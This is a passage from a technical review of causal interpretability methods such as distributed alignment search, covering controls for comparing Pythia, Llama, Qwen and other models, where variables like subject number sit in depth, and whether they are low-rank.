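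Search settings can also change the trend across model sizes. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the direction. When Arora and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.005, the DAS effect rose from 1.63 to 3.91 in the 14M model and from 5.57 to 7.55 in the 70M model. The effect in the 70M model was 3.4 times as large as in the 14M model at the lower rate, but only 1.9 times as large at the higher rate. The team tuned the rate on the three smallest models and used 0.005 for all nine.

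Searching an untrained network is the most direct test of whether the search would succeed in any network. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on checkpoints of the 1B model for two tasks and found an effect at every checkpoint, including the one from before training. An untrained network still turns different words into different vectors, and its output depends on those vectors, which gradient descent can exploit. The test sentences are new, but they come from the same templates and word lists as the sentences used to train DAS, so a direction that merely separates those words can pass the test.

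### How a swap can work through an unused route

DAS often moves the output further than replacing the whole vector does, even though it changes only one direction. An example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who warned in 2023 of an "interpretability illusion" in subspace swaps, helps to explain why. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, work through the same example in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and dispute Makelov et al.'s conclusion.

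The network in the example copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 · (first unit) + 2 · (second unit) + 1 · (third unit) = x

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third unit passes information from the input to the output.

For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We can swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which involves only the first two units. The states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as for the source input, but the third unit still has its base value of 1. The swap activates the second unit, which is normally zero, using the difference between the inputs in the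 first unit, which has no effect on the output.

If the second unit's weight were 20 instead of 2, the network would still copy its input, because that unit is always zero. Swapping the whole vector would still give 5, but the one-direction swap would give 20·2 + 1 = 41. DAS's training objective favors any direction that makes the source's answer more likely, including directions that use units like this one, which are normally inactive but can strongly affect the output. This is one plausible explanation for the gap between DAS and whole-vector swaps in CausalGym, although Arora and colleagues don't test it.

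Makelov and colleagues proposed a check that splits the direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next set of weights and a part that does, then swaps along the second part alone. They consider it a sign of illusion if the effect shrinks a lot, because the original swap then depended on the first part to distinguish between inputs.

Wu and colleagues object that this check rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit. The part of it that passes through the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

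This counterexample depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45, while the swap formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the vector and say that this would make the loss even larger. In this example, rescaling removes the loss, because the swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. But the suspicious direction through the first two units also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check gives both directions the same result. Without rescaling, the check ranks them in the wrong order, since the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps 20%. The check is therefore unreliable in this counterexample with or without rescaling.

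They also argue more generally that the states produced by real inputs usually differ partly along directions that don't affect the output of the next weights, so a direction that faithfully follows those differences will also have a part with no effect. On this view, the effect they describe reflects how the network represents things and shouldn't be called an "illusion".

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the position of a name in the indirect object task, in which the model must name the recipient of something. At one site, inside the MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), the swaps reached an IIA of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got about 4% in the MLP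 and 70% in the residual stream of the same layer. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on the fractional drop in the gap between the two names' scores. That measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged.

A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. It may not work for any other fact.

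These objections weaken the claim that researchers have found such illusions in real language models, but the risk remains for comparisons between models. In the toy network, every real input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs. A swap that depends on such a state shows what the network could do if someone put it in that state. Two models may well both have silent routes of this kind without sharing any mechanism.

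### With a flexible enough map, every network passes

Everything so far concerns straight directions. The theorem that Sutter and colleagues prove is about alignment maps that can be any invertible function. With such a map, every swap can give the answer that the chosen algorithm predicts, whichever algorithm for the task that is. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
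2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, so no layer loses information about the input. They prove that this holds for transformers with random weights, apart from cases of zero probability and rounding errors.
3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable from some internal state.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
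5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since every input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and write that value into one coordinate. The map itself performs this computation, regardless of what the network computes. The spare coordinates keep the remaining information. After a swap, the map converts the new combination of coordinates into a network state that leads to the answer the algorithm prescribes. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

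DAS can't use this construction, because a rotation treats every state in the same way and can't look up inputs one at a time. A linear search can therefore fail, which makes a failure informative. But the CausalGym controls show that not every linear success is trustworthy.

The difference is clearest in an experiment where Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. They took a logical task that two algorithms can solve and trained a small network to use one of them in its second layer. With a linear map, that algorithm scored a perfect IIA in that layer, and the other scored about 0.75. When they trained a network to use the other algorithm instead, that one scored a perfect IIA and the first scored about 0.65. The linear search therefore identified the right algorithm in both cases, although the wrong one still scored well above zero. Non-linear maps almost completely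 removed the difference between the two scores in both cases.

Non-linear maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, a linear search for the pairs' equality worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, while a non-linear search worked almost perfectly in all three. Researchers comparing a variable's depth in two models therefore need the same kind of map for both, since a more powerful map can make the variable appear to be in every layer.

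Their experiments with language models use Pythia at 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M and the indirect object task. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the two names appear. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the second name is repeated, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If the first name is repeated, the answer is the second. Each swap replaces half of the re-expressed vector in the middle layer, or 512 dimensions in the 410M model. They train the map on two passes through a million interventions, far more than CausalGym's 400 examples.

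Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but with a non-linear map the search reached a perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the small models' vectors point in increasingly similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

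The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, even before that point. Non-linear maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

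The score rose when the ability did, which is encouraging for linear searches. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear search may partly learn the task itself.

### New words separate trained from untrained models

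The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a search will find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In the small network that compares pairs of objects, the variable that stores the first object's identity scored about 50% even with a non-linear map. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the map couldn't score above 55% on those same examples. When trained on only 1,000, it scored above 99%. The map had enough capacity to memorize the small set, but not to learn a rule that covered the large one.

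A stricter test had the same effect in Pythia. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no alignment in the randomly initialized 410M model, even with the complex maps. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably high.

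This result limits how far the instrument view can go. The search could fit a random network when it could rely on familiar names, but what it found carried over to unfamiliar names only in the trained network. The result is also a reason to be careful with CausalGym's scores, since its training and test sentences share vocabulary. A direction for subject number that the search learns from "author" and "senator" should also work for "child" and "children", where the plural doesn't end in "s".

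### What a single score can hide

Even a legitimate score is an average over many pairs of inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how this average can hide a systematic failure. They trained a small GPT-2 model to judge logical statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They then used DAS to search for a variable holding the final answer and found a site in a middle layer with an IIA of about 0.78.

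Li and colleagues tested whether the site's score of 0.78 meant that it held a noisy version of the answer. They linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted result, then looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. Nearly all the inputs in that group had "A and B" false. For those inputs, the answer depends only on C, so swaps give the same results whether the site tracks C alone or the answer.

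The wrong variable would have an expected IIA of 0.81, close to the observed score, if the site held only C and the network got "A and B" from elsewhere. A swap would then fail only when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". C is false half the time. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of random pairs differ on it. The swap would therefore fail about 19% of the time.

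Two language models could have the same IIA but fail on different inputs. For example, one might track subject number only in short sentences and the other only for common nouns. Comparing which pairs succeed in each model would therefore test agreement better than comparing the two averages. Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so that one can check whether the pattern holds beyond the original sample.

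Scores can also change between repeated runs. Sutter and colleagues repeated their search on versions of the 410M model trained from five random seeds. Most gave the same result as before, but one version never learned the task. Another learned it, but the search found no good alignment in the trained model, even with a non-linear map. Such a map should exist according to the theorem, so they suspect that their training failed to find it, and they note that they didn't tune the training settings extensively.

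The searches often stayed at a low IIA for a long time and then improved abruptly, so a failed search is weak evidence that a variable is missing. For one untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped. Stopping at step 5,000 would have led to the opposite conclusion about that network. CausalGym's tables give one score for each task and model, with no spread over repeated searches, so it is hard to know whether a small difference between two model sizes is real.

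### Controls for a comparison between models

A comparison of models such as Pythia and Llama needs several baselines for each model. The simplest is a random subspace of the same rank as the one being tested. Swapping a random subspace of k dimensions in a vector of length d moves the base state, on average, k/d of the way toward the source state. Swapping one direction out of 4,096 barely moves it, and random directions in CausalGym never averaged more than 0.05. Swapping half of the dimensions, as Sutter and colleagues do, moves it halfway, which may be enough to change many answers. A rank-1 baseline would therefore make a rank-512 search seem far more successful than it is.

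The control task measures how much gradient descent can achieve by optimizing for the answer, which random subspaces can't measure. It is most useful when the arbitrary words are about as common as the real answers and are the same part of speech, which avoids the problem with "give". Selectivity is a fairer basis than the raw effect for comparing models of different widths, because the search has more freedom when vectors are longer. The whole-vector swap is also a useful comparison. If a single direction has a much larger effect than the whole vector, part of that effect probably comes from states that the model doesn't normally produce.

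Running the search on an untrained network of the same design shows how much the architecture and the input words contribute to its success. This control doesn't require public checkpoints, since researchers can build a Llama or Qwen model with random weights from its published design. The search should use the same data, rank and number of steps on both networks, because a map that fails after 100 steps may succeed after 10,000.

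Testing on new templates and new words is probably the most demanding of these controls, since new names separated the trained 410M model from the random one. For subject number, researchers could learn the direction from sentences with a phrase such as "near the senators" and test it on sentences with different nouns and a clause such as "that the customers hated".

Finally, a comparison needs several seeds for the search and, where possible, for the network, because a difference between Pythia and Llama means little if two seeds of the same Pythia model differ just as much. Repeating the search shows how much of a difference comes from the starting directions. Retraining the network shows how much two models differ when only their initial weights and data order change. Pythia has public versions trained with different seeds, but if a family releases only one finished model, researchers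 can repeat only the search.

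## Do models hold the same variable at the same depth?

A search with good controls can establish that Pythia and Llama both have a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural. Whether that variable sits at the same depth in both models is a separate question, and it needs careful wording because a transformer can't confine a feature of its input to one layer.

### Why no single layer has the variable

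CausalGym's search over sites relies on the fact that layers communicate only through the residual stream. The same fact leads to a short argument about depth. Let S_ℓ be the full set of vectors after layer ℓ, one for each token position, and let g_ℓ be everything the model computes above that layer. For every layer,

output = g_ℓ(S_ℓ)

Suppose a model chooses the right verb after both "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". Information has to pass through every layer to reach the output, so if S_ℓ were the same for both sentences at even one layer, the outputs would be the same too. S_ℓ must therefore differ between the sentences after every layer, and since they differ only in the number of the subject, that difference carries the number.

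Any model that gets these verbs right has the subject's number at layer 12, and also at layers 3 and 11. Finding it at layer 12 of two models therefore doesn't show any special similarity between them.

The path from the noun to the last token also starts and ends in the same place in every model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer must logically succeed.

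Models can differ only in the route between the noun and the last token, and swaps can measure it. A swap at the noun after layer ℓ affects only the layers above ℓ, so it works only while those layers still take the number from the noun. A swap at the last token starts to work once the number has arrived there. Models can be compared by the relative depth at which the last-token swap begins to have a larger effect than the noun swap. If that happens at layer 8 of a 16-layer model and layer 14 of a 28-layer model, the number moves halfway up in both.

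The argument does not establish what form the information takes. Low layers might encode that the noun is "authors", and high layers that the next word is "are". DAS learns a new direction at each layer, so it can succeed at every layer without finding the same variable.

The argument also covers only features of the input. A variable the model must compute, such as which of four answers is right, can't exist before the layers that compute it, and it can disappear once later layers have used it. Researchers can also compare the depth at which such a variable first appears.

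### The route through four multilingual models

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, followed this kind of movement in four models. Two, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion), come from projects that each aimed to cover more than 60 languages. The other two, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, handle several languages, but Meta didn't build them mainly for that purpose.

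The experiments use three grammatical constructions:

- In number agreement, "The man near the cabinet" needs "is" and "The men near the cabinet" needs "are".
- In pronoun gender, "James lied because" leads to "he" and "Mary lied because" to "she".
- In the filler-gap construction, "I know that she saw" still needs an object, so a word like "the" can follow, while "I know what she saw" is complete and can end with a period.

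The fifteen languages include Italian, Farsi and Korean. Not every language has every construction (Chinese has no grammatical number, for example), but seven appear in all three.

For each language, Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for each layer and sentence position, then tested each direction on 100 unseen sentence pairs. In all four models, swaps worked at early positions in early layers, at middle positions in middle layers and at the final position in late layers.

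Part of this pattern would appear in any transformer that does the task, because the start and end of the path are fixed. But the design doesn't force the information to stop in between. An attention head could carry the number straight from "man" to the end of "the cabinet", yet all four models passed it through the intermediate words. This shows that the models share a route, but it is much less precise as evidence about depth, because two models that make the final move at 40% and 60% of their depth could both fit a description in terms of early, middle and late layers.

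The study's evidence about depth is firmer for languages within one model. A direction learned from one language also changed the output in other languages at the same layer and the matching position. The effects were consistently larger than in two controls. One control tested the same direction on arbitrary words such as "dog" and "run", and the other tested it on a different construction. Each model therefore uses the same sites for different languages to a considerable extent. This is easier to achieve than agreement between models, because all the languages share one set of weights.

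Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more between languages, since fewer parameters should encourage reuse. They fitted a statistical model that predicted transfer strength from the grammatical distance between two languages, model size, and the interaction between distance and size. Transfer was weaker between more distant languages at all nine sentence positions tested. Model size had no significant effect of its own at any position, although distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three of them.

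This isn't evidence that depth stays the same across model sizes, because the strength of transfer is the highest score over all layers and doesn't record which layer produced it. Four models are also a small sample for estimating an effect of size, and the largest has only 3.4 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 170 times in the Pythia suite.

### Scores by layer in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

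Mueller and colleagues ran DAS at every layer of models from different companies, using the same tasks. Their simplest task is multiple choice. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks what color the box is, and lists four lettered options. The proposed causal model has two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter at that position.

Suitable source inputs can separate these variables. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base input, where the letters run from A to D, and second in the source input, where the letters are W, X, Y and Z. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "X".

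Other tasks use grade-school science questions in the same format, facts about cities, and two-digit addition. The table gives the IIA of DAS in percent, first averaged over all layers and then at the best layer.

| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, position of right option | 77 / 93 | 77 / 91 | 78 / 100 |
| Multiple choice, letter of right option | 95 / 97 | 94 / 100 | 86 / 95 |
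| Science questions, position | 76 / 88 | 74 / 84 | not run |
| Science questions, letter | 88 / 94 | 88 / 99 | not run |
| City, continent | 75 / 85 | 75 / 83 | not run |
| City, country | 57 / 67 | 58 / 64 | not run |
| City, language | 62 / 70 | 63 / 70 | not run |
| Addition, carrying the one | 31 / 35 | 54 / 65 | not run |

At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one. A variable that moves between positions can therefore still score well at every layer, as long as the search covers the positions it passes through. The letter nearly does this in the multiple-choice task, where its average across layers is only 2 points below its best layer in Gemma and 6 points below in Llama. The position of the right option averages 14 to 22 points below its best layer in the three models. We would expect this of a variable the model has to compute, since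 the lowest layers can't yet hold the result.

The averages for Gemma and Llama differ by at most 2 points for every variable except the carry, even though Llama has four times as many parameters. These averages don't show whether the variables are at the same depth, because a variable that DAS can find only in the lower two thirds of one model would get the same average as one it can find only in the upper two thirds of another. CausalGym's averages have the same limitation.

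In Gemma's middle layers, single-layer DAS finds the position of the right option first at the token for the correct letter and then at the last token. For the country of a city, it reaches high accuracy in layers 18 and 19 of 26, around 70% of the way up. Comparing depth across model families would require finding the corresponding layers in Llama and Qwen with the same inputs.

The choice of inputs matters a lot, as the addition task shows. In 17 + 75, the units add up to more than 9, so a person adding on paper carries a one to the tens. When Mueller and colleagues looked for this carry in Llama using pairs of sums that differ in the carry, it seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers.

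One of their examples shows why that result is misleading. The base is 17 + 75 = 92, which has a carry, and the source is 11 + 71 = 82, which doesn't. Removing the carry from the base should turn 92 into 82. But 82 is also the source's own answer, so a swap that copies the tens digit of the answer would also pass the test. When Mueller and colleagues used random pairs, in which the source's answer doesn't reveal the carry, the search failed completely. The middle layers probably held the tens digit of the answer. If a second model had shown the same peak, it would have seemed that both models held the carry at the same depth, when possibly neither represents it.

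### Context or memory in Llama, Mistral and Gemma

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) compare depth more directly in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Their variable is whether a model should answer from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. For example, a prompt states that the capital of France is London, tells the model either to follow or to ignore this context, and asks for the capital. The right answer is "London" if the instruction is to follow the context and "Paris" if it is to ignore it. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, which then did the task with 85 to 95% accuracy.

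They looked for the layers at which the instruction reaches the last token:

1. They took two prompts that differ only in the instruction, and copied what the attention heads write at the last token from one run to the other, starting with the lowest layers.
2. They included more layers until the source prompt's answer became likely at some point in the network. To check this, they decoded the intermediate states into words with the model itself. The default threshold was a probability of 0.88.
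3. They then dropped layers from the bottom of the range for as long as the answer stayed above the threshold.
4. They learned a single direction in the residual stream after the last layer of the remaining range.

This procedure finds where information arrives, which is the quantity to compare according to the bottleneck argument. In Llama, the range was layers 12 to 16, so the search for the direction was run at layer 16. Setting the value along this one direction by hand, with no instruction in the prompt, gave the right answer to both versions of a question 83% of the time, compared with 95% with the instruction and no intervention.

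The instruction reaches the last token well before the model selects an answer. In Llama, the answer from the context remained unlikely until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 uses the value set earlier to bring in either the answer from the context or the one from memory. A variable that controls the choice can therefore be at one depth and have its effects at another, and a search for only the largest change in the answer might confuse the two.

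The paper's code repository, posted by kdu4108, lists the layer for each model. It is layer 16 of 32 in both Llama and Mistral, a relative depth of 0.50, and layer 27 of 42 in Gemma, a relative depth of 0.64.

These figures suggest rough agreement. In all three models, a single direction controls the choice, and it lies past the lower layers but not close to the end. The exact match between Llama and Mistral is weaker evidence than it seems, since the two models have the same number of layers and a similar design. Gemma differs more in design, and its layer is 14 percentage points deeper. Testing one model per family can't show whether this difference comes from the family, the number of layers or the search.

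The search algorithm returns one set of layers that is enough to change the answer, but other sets may work as well. Minder and colleagues found that different sets of layers could achieve the same result. For example, the context's answer could enter through layers above 23 alone. For parts of the Llama analysis, they first reported layers they had picked by hand, which differed slightly from those the algorithm later chose.

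Different sets of components can therefore implement the same mechanism, even in a single network. Retraining with a different seed adds to the variation, since the most important attention heads were in different layers across the copies of Pythia 14M. If such differences also shift the layer at which a variable moves, two copies of one model could hold the variable at different depths while doing the task in much the same way. A gap of a few layers between Llama and Gemma is hard to interpret without knowing how large this variation is.

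### The best layer for correctness

The clearest evidence against a common depth concerns whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models right and wrong answers from *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell right from wrong. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

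The table shows the layer with the best probe in each model, counting the first layer as 1.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Relative depth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 of 24 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 of 36 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 16 of 26 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
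| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 13 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2 | 7B | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | 7B | 24 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 33 of 48 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The best probe is in the last layer in all three GPT-2 models, and between 46% and 75% of the way through the layers in the eight newer models. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, more than any newer model except Qwen2.5 14B, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain the difference.

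Cho and colleagues say the best layer moves earlier as models grow. That holds when GPT-2 is compared with the other models, but not among the eight newer models. The best layer is 56% of the way through the smallest of these and 75% of the way through both models with 7 billion parameters. Family may matter more than size. The best layer averages 52% for the three Llama models and 68% for the three Qwen models, although three models per family are too few to be sure.

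Size may not explain the difference between GPT-2 and the other models either. The GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, are the only ones in the comparison with fewer than a billion parameters, but they are also the only ones without instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning. Testing the untuned versions of Llama and Qwen would help, because they have the same sizes and layers as the tuned ones.

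The evidence is also weaker than a DAS result would be. A probe shows where correctness is easiest for a linear classifier to read, but the model may use it elsewhere or not at all. Cho and colleagues ran DAS on five of the models, but only at the layer they had already chosen with the probe. Those runs tested how many dimensions carry the variable and couldn't reveal a better layer.

The best layer is also somewhat uncertain. The AUC varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between splits of the questions, so if several neighboring layers score within that margin, which one scores highest may be largely chance. A full curve of scores by layer would show whether Llama's best layer at 46% depth and Qwen's at 75% are distinct peaks or points on broad, overlapping plateaus.

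Other measurements from the same study are consistent with models having similar stages. Within a model, probes from nearby layers used similar directions, and the similarity dropped between groups of layers. Cho and colleagues interpret these groups as an early stage that extracts features of the tokens, a middle stage that combines meanings, and a late stage where correctness becomes easy to read. They also estimated that the activations as a whole vary in 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers but only 8 to 12 at the best layers, so the models were more alike there. Models may therefore go through similar stages that begin and end at different depths.

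### Narrow and wide Pythia models differ in late layers

Comparing models by relative depth assumes that layers at the same relative depth, such as nine tenths of the way up, do a similar job in each model. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* gives a reason to doubt this. It covers seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families.

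In the model's final step, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. This matrix responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others. The measure, called Subspace PGA, tests whether the distances between a layer's vectors line up more closely with the directions the unembedding responds to strongly than with random subspaces of the same size. If they do, the layer's geometry is organized for prediction.

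All the models had this organization in their intermediate layers, and at its peak it was far stronger than chance would produce. But Pythia models with vectors of length 1,024 or less gradually lost it in their late layers during training, even as their predictions improved. Models with vectors of length 2,048 or more kept it throughout.

In the Pythia suite, this puts the dividing line between the 410M- and 1B-parameter models. The number of layers can't account for the split, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but fall on opposite sides of it. Layer 22 is therefore at the same relative depth in both models, but its geometry differs between them in an important way.

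The implication for a single variable is less clear. Xu traces the loss to a few dominant directions that move away from those the unembedding uses. They hide the underlying structure without destroying it, and removing them restores the alignment. A subspace search is not limited to these directions, so it might still find subject number in the late layers of a narrow model. An ordinary measure of similarity between layers would be affected more, since dominant directions contribute most to distances.

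Distances can also be a poor guide to what matters for the output. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final vector in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. Two models could therefore look alike at some depth by a distance-based measure and still differ in the directions that decide between "is" and "are".

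Late layers become less organized for prediction in small Pythia models, while the last layer is the best place to read correctness in small GPT-2 models. The measures differ, so these findings don't contradict each other. But explaining differences in depth by size alone would require saying why small size seems to favor late layers in GPT-2 and not in Pythia.

### How the choice of site can decide the answer

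Researchers often report one layer per model, and how they choose it can by itself produce agreement or disagreement between models. For example, a comparison of Qwen, Pythia and Falcon3 (a model family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) studied mental spaces, the separate situations that a text sets up, such as what is true and what a character believes. It used layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, layer 19 of 32 in Pythia and layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3.

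The relative depths are 0.94 in Qwen and 0.59 in both Pythia and Falcon3. These figures don't show whether the models hold the variable at the same depth, because the researchers searched for the best layer only in Qwen. They set the other two layers by a rule of thumb, apparently three fifths of the way up, since three fifths of 32 is 19.2 and three fifths of 22 is 13.2. Pythia and Falcon3 match because the same rule applied to both. Qwen differs because its layer came from a search, and a search in Pythia might also have ended near the top.

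Searching every model in the same way removes this problem but can introduce another. In the last layers of any model, the vector at the last token has to contain information about the answer. A search that picks the layer with the largest effect at that token will therefore tend to favor late layers, even if the variable arrived much earlier. Two models could then both have their "best" layer at 90% of their depth, although one moves the variable to the last token at 30% and the other at 70%. The procedure used for Llama, Mistral and Gemma avoids this by looking for the layer where the variable arrives.

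Depths can also be matched only approximately. In a model with 16 layers, such as Pythia 1B or Llama-3.2 1B, one layer is 6% of the depth, so a difference of 5 percentage points from another model can't mean much. Layer numbering matters a little too. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model is at 50% of its depth if numbering starts at 1, and at 53% if it starts at 0, as in Cho and colleagues' original figures.

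For subject number, one could compare models by making swaps at the noun, at the words in between and at the last token, in every layer of each model. Arora and colleagues made such grids for nine sizes of Pythia. If the same were done for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using the same sentences and repeating each search several times, the grids would show the layer where swaps at the last token start to have more effect than swaps at the noun, and whether that layer varies more between families than between two runs of the same search.

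## Is the variable low-rank in every model?

Searches for causal variables in language models have swapped anywhere from one dimension to more than a thousand. The large numbers do not by themselves refute the low-rank encoding hypothesis, because researchers often choose the rank before the search, and a successful swap at that rank is little evidence of whether fewer dimensions would have been enough.

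### What a working swap establishes

If swapping k dimensions changes the answer as the causal model predicts, k dimensions are enough to control the variable at that site. The rest of the vector may still contain information about the variable, and a smaller swap might also have worked.

Suppose a model stores the subject's grammatical number twice, in two coordinates that are both −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. It outputs "are" if 3 times the first coordinate plus the second is above zero. The base input is singular, (−1, −1), and the source input is plural, (1, 1). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1), and 3 − 1 = 2, so the output changes to "are". This one-dimensional swap works for every pair of inputs, but the second coordinate still holds the base subject's number, and a probe could read it there without error.

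A swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) changes both copies and also works every time. So two research teams could find different directions in the same model, both report a rank of 1, and both be right. Testing whether a subspace holds all of the information requires a different experiment, such as the removal and preservation tests that Guerner and colleagues ran on GPT-2 and Llama 2. In those tests, a single direction for grammatical number held far less than all of the information.

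To find the smallest rank that works, a researcher repeats the search with one dimension, then two, four and so on, and compares each score with that of random subspaces of the same size. Few comparisons between models include such a sweep. CausalGym, the comparison of four multilingual models, and the experiments on context and memory in Llama, Mistral and Gemma all used a single direction, so they could not detect differences in rank between models.

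### A variable with two values needs only one direction for its averages

For a variable like number, there is also an arithmetic reason to expect a rank of 1. Take a variable with m values, and let μ₁ to μₘ be the average vectors at a site for inputs with each value. Let p₁ to pₘ be the shares of inputs with each value, and let μ̄ be the average over all inputs. Then

p₁(μ₁ − μ̄) + p₂(μ₂ − μ̄) + … + pₘ(μₘ − μ̄) = 0

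Each of these m differences is determined by the others, so they span at most m − 1 dimensions. If the variable has two values, they span only one dimension, along the line through the two averages. This is true of any network, including an untrained one.

Success with one direction is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores a binary variable, though it does rule out some encodings. Suppose singular subjects produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and plural subjects produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so they don't define a direction. Swapping either coordinate alone gives the right result for half of the pairs, while swapping both always works. This binary variable has rank 2, so the m − 1 limit applies to the averages, not to the rank.

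The rank can also be lower than m − 1. The numbers from 1 to 10 could lie in order along one line, although ten averages could span nine dimensions. The seven days of the week could lie on a circle, with day d at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). Swapping one direction isn't enough to change the day on this circle. If the base is day 0, at (1, 0), and the source is day 2, at (−0.22, 0.97), swapping only the first coordinate gives (−0.22, 0), a point inside the circle that matches no day.

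In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported circular features for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. The same two-dimensional shape therefore occurs in more than one family. This contradicts the idea that every variable is a single direction, but it fits the low-rank encoding hypothesis well because two dimensions is still low-rank.

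### One direction or four in Qwen, Pythia and Falcon3

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, ran a sweep in three model families. Their variable is the context in which a statement holds. A typical item states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. A model has to track which color belongs to which context. The nine types of context include paintings, beliefs, dreams, movies, the past and hypothetical situations. Each item gives an object two of four possible colors, and the order of the two statements is random.

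They used DAS at the last mention of the object, training the swap to make the model give the color that was correct in the source item's context. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B, on items that weren't used in the search.

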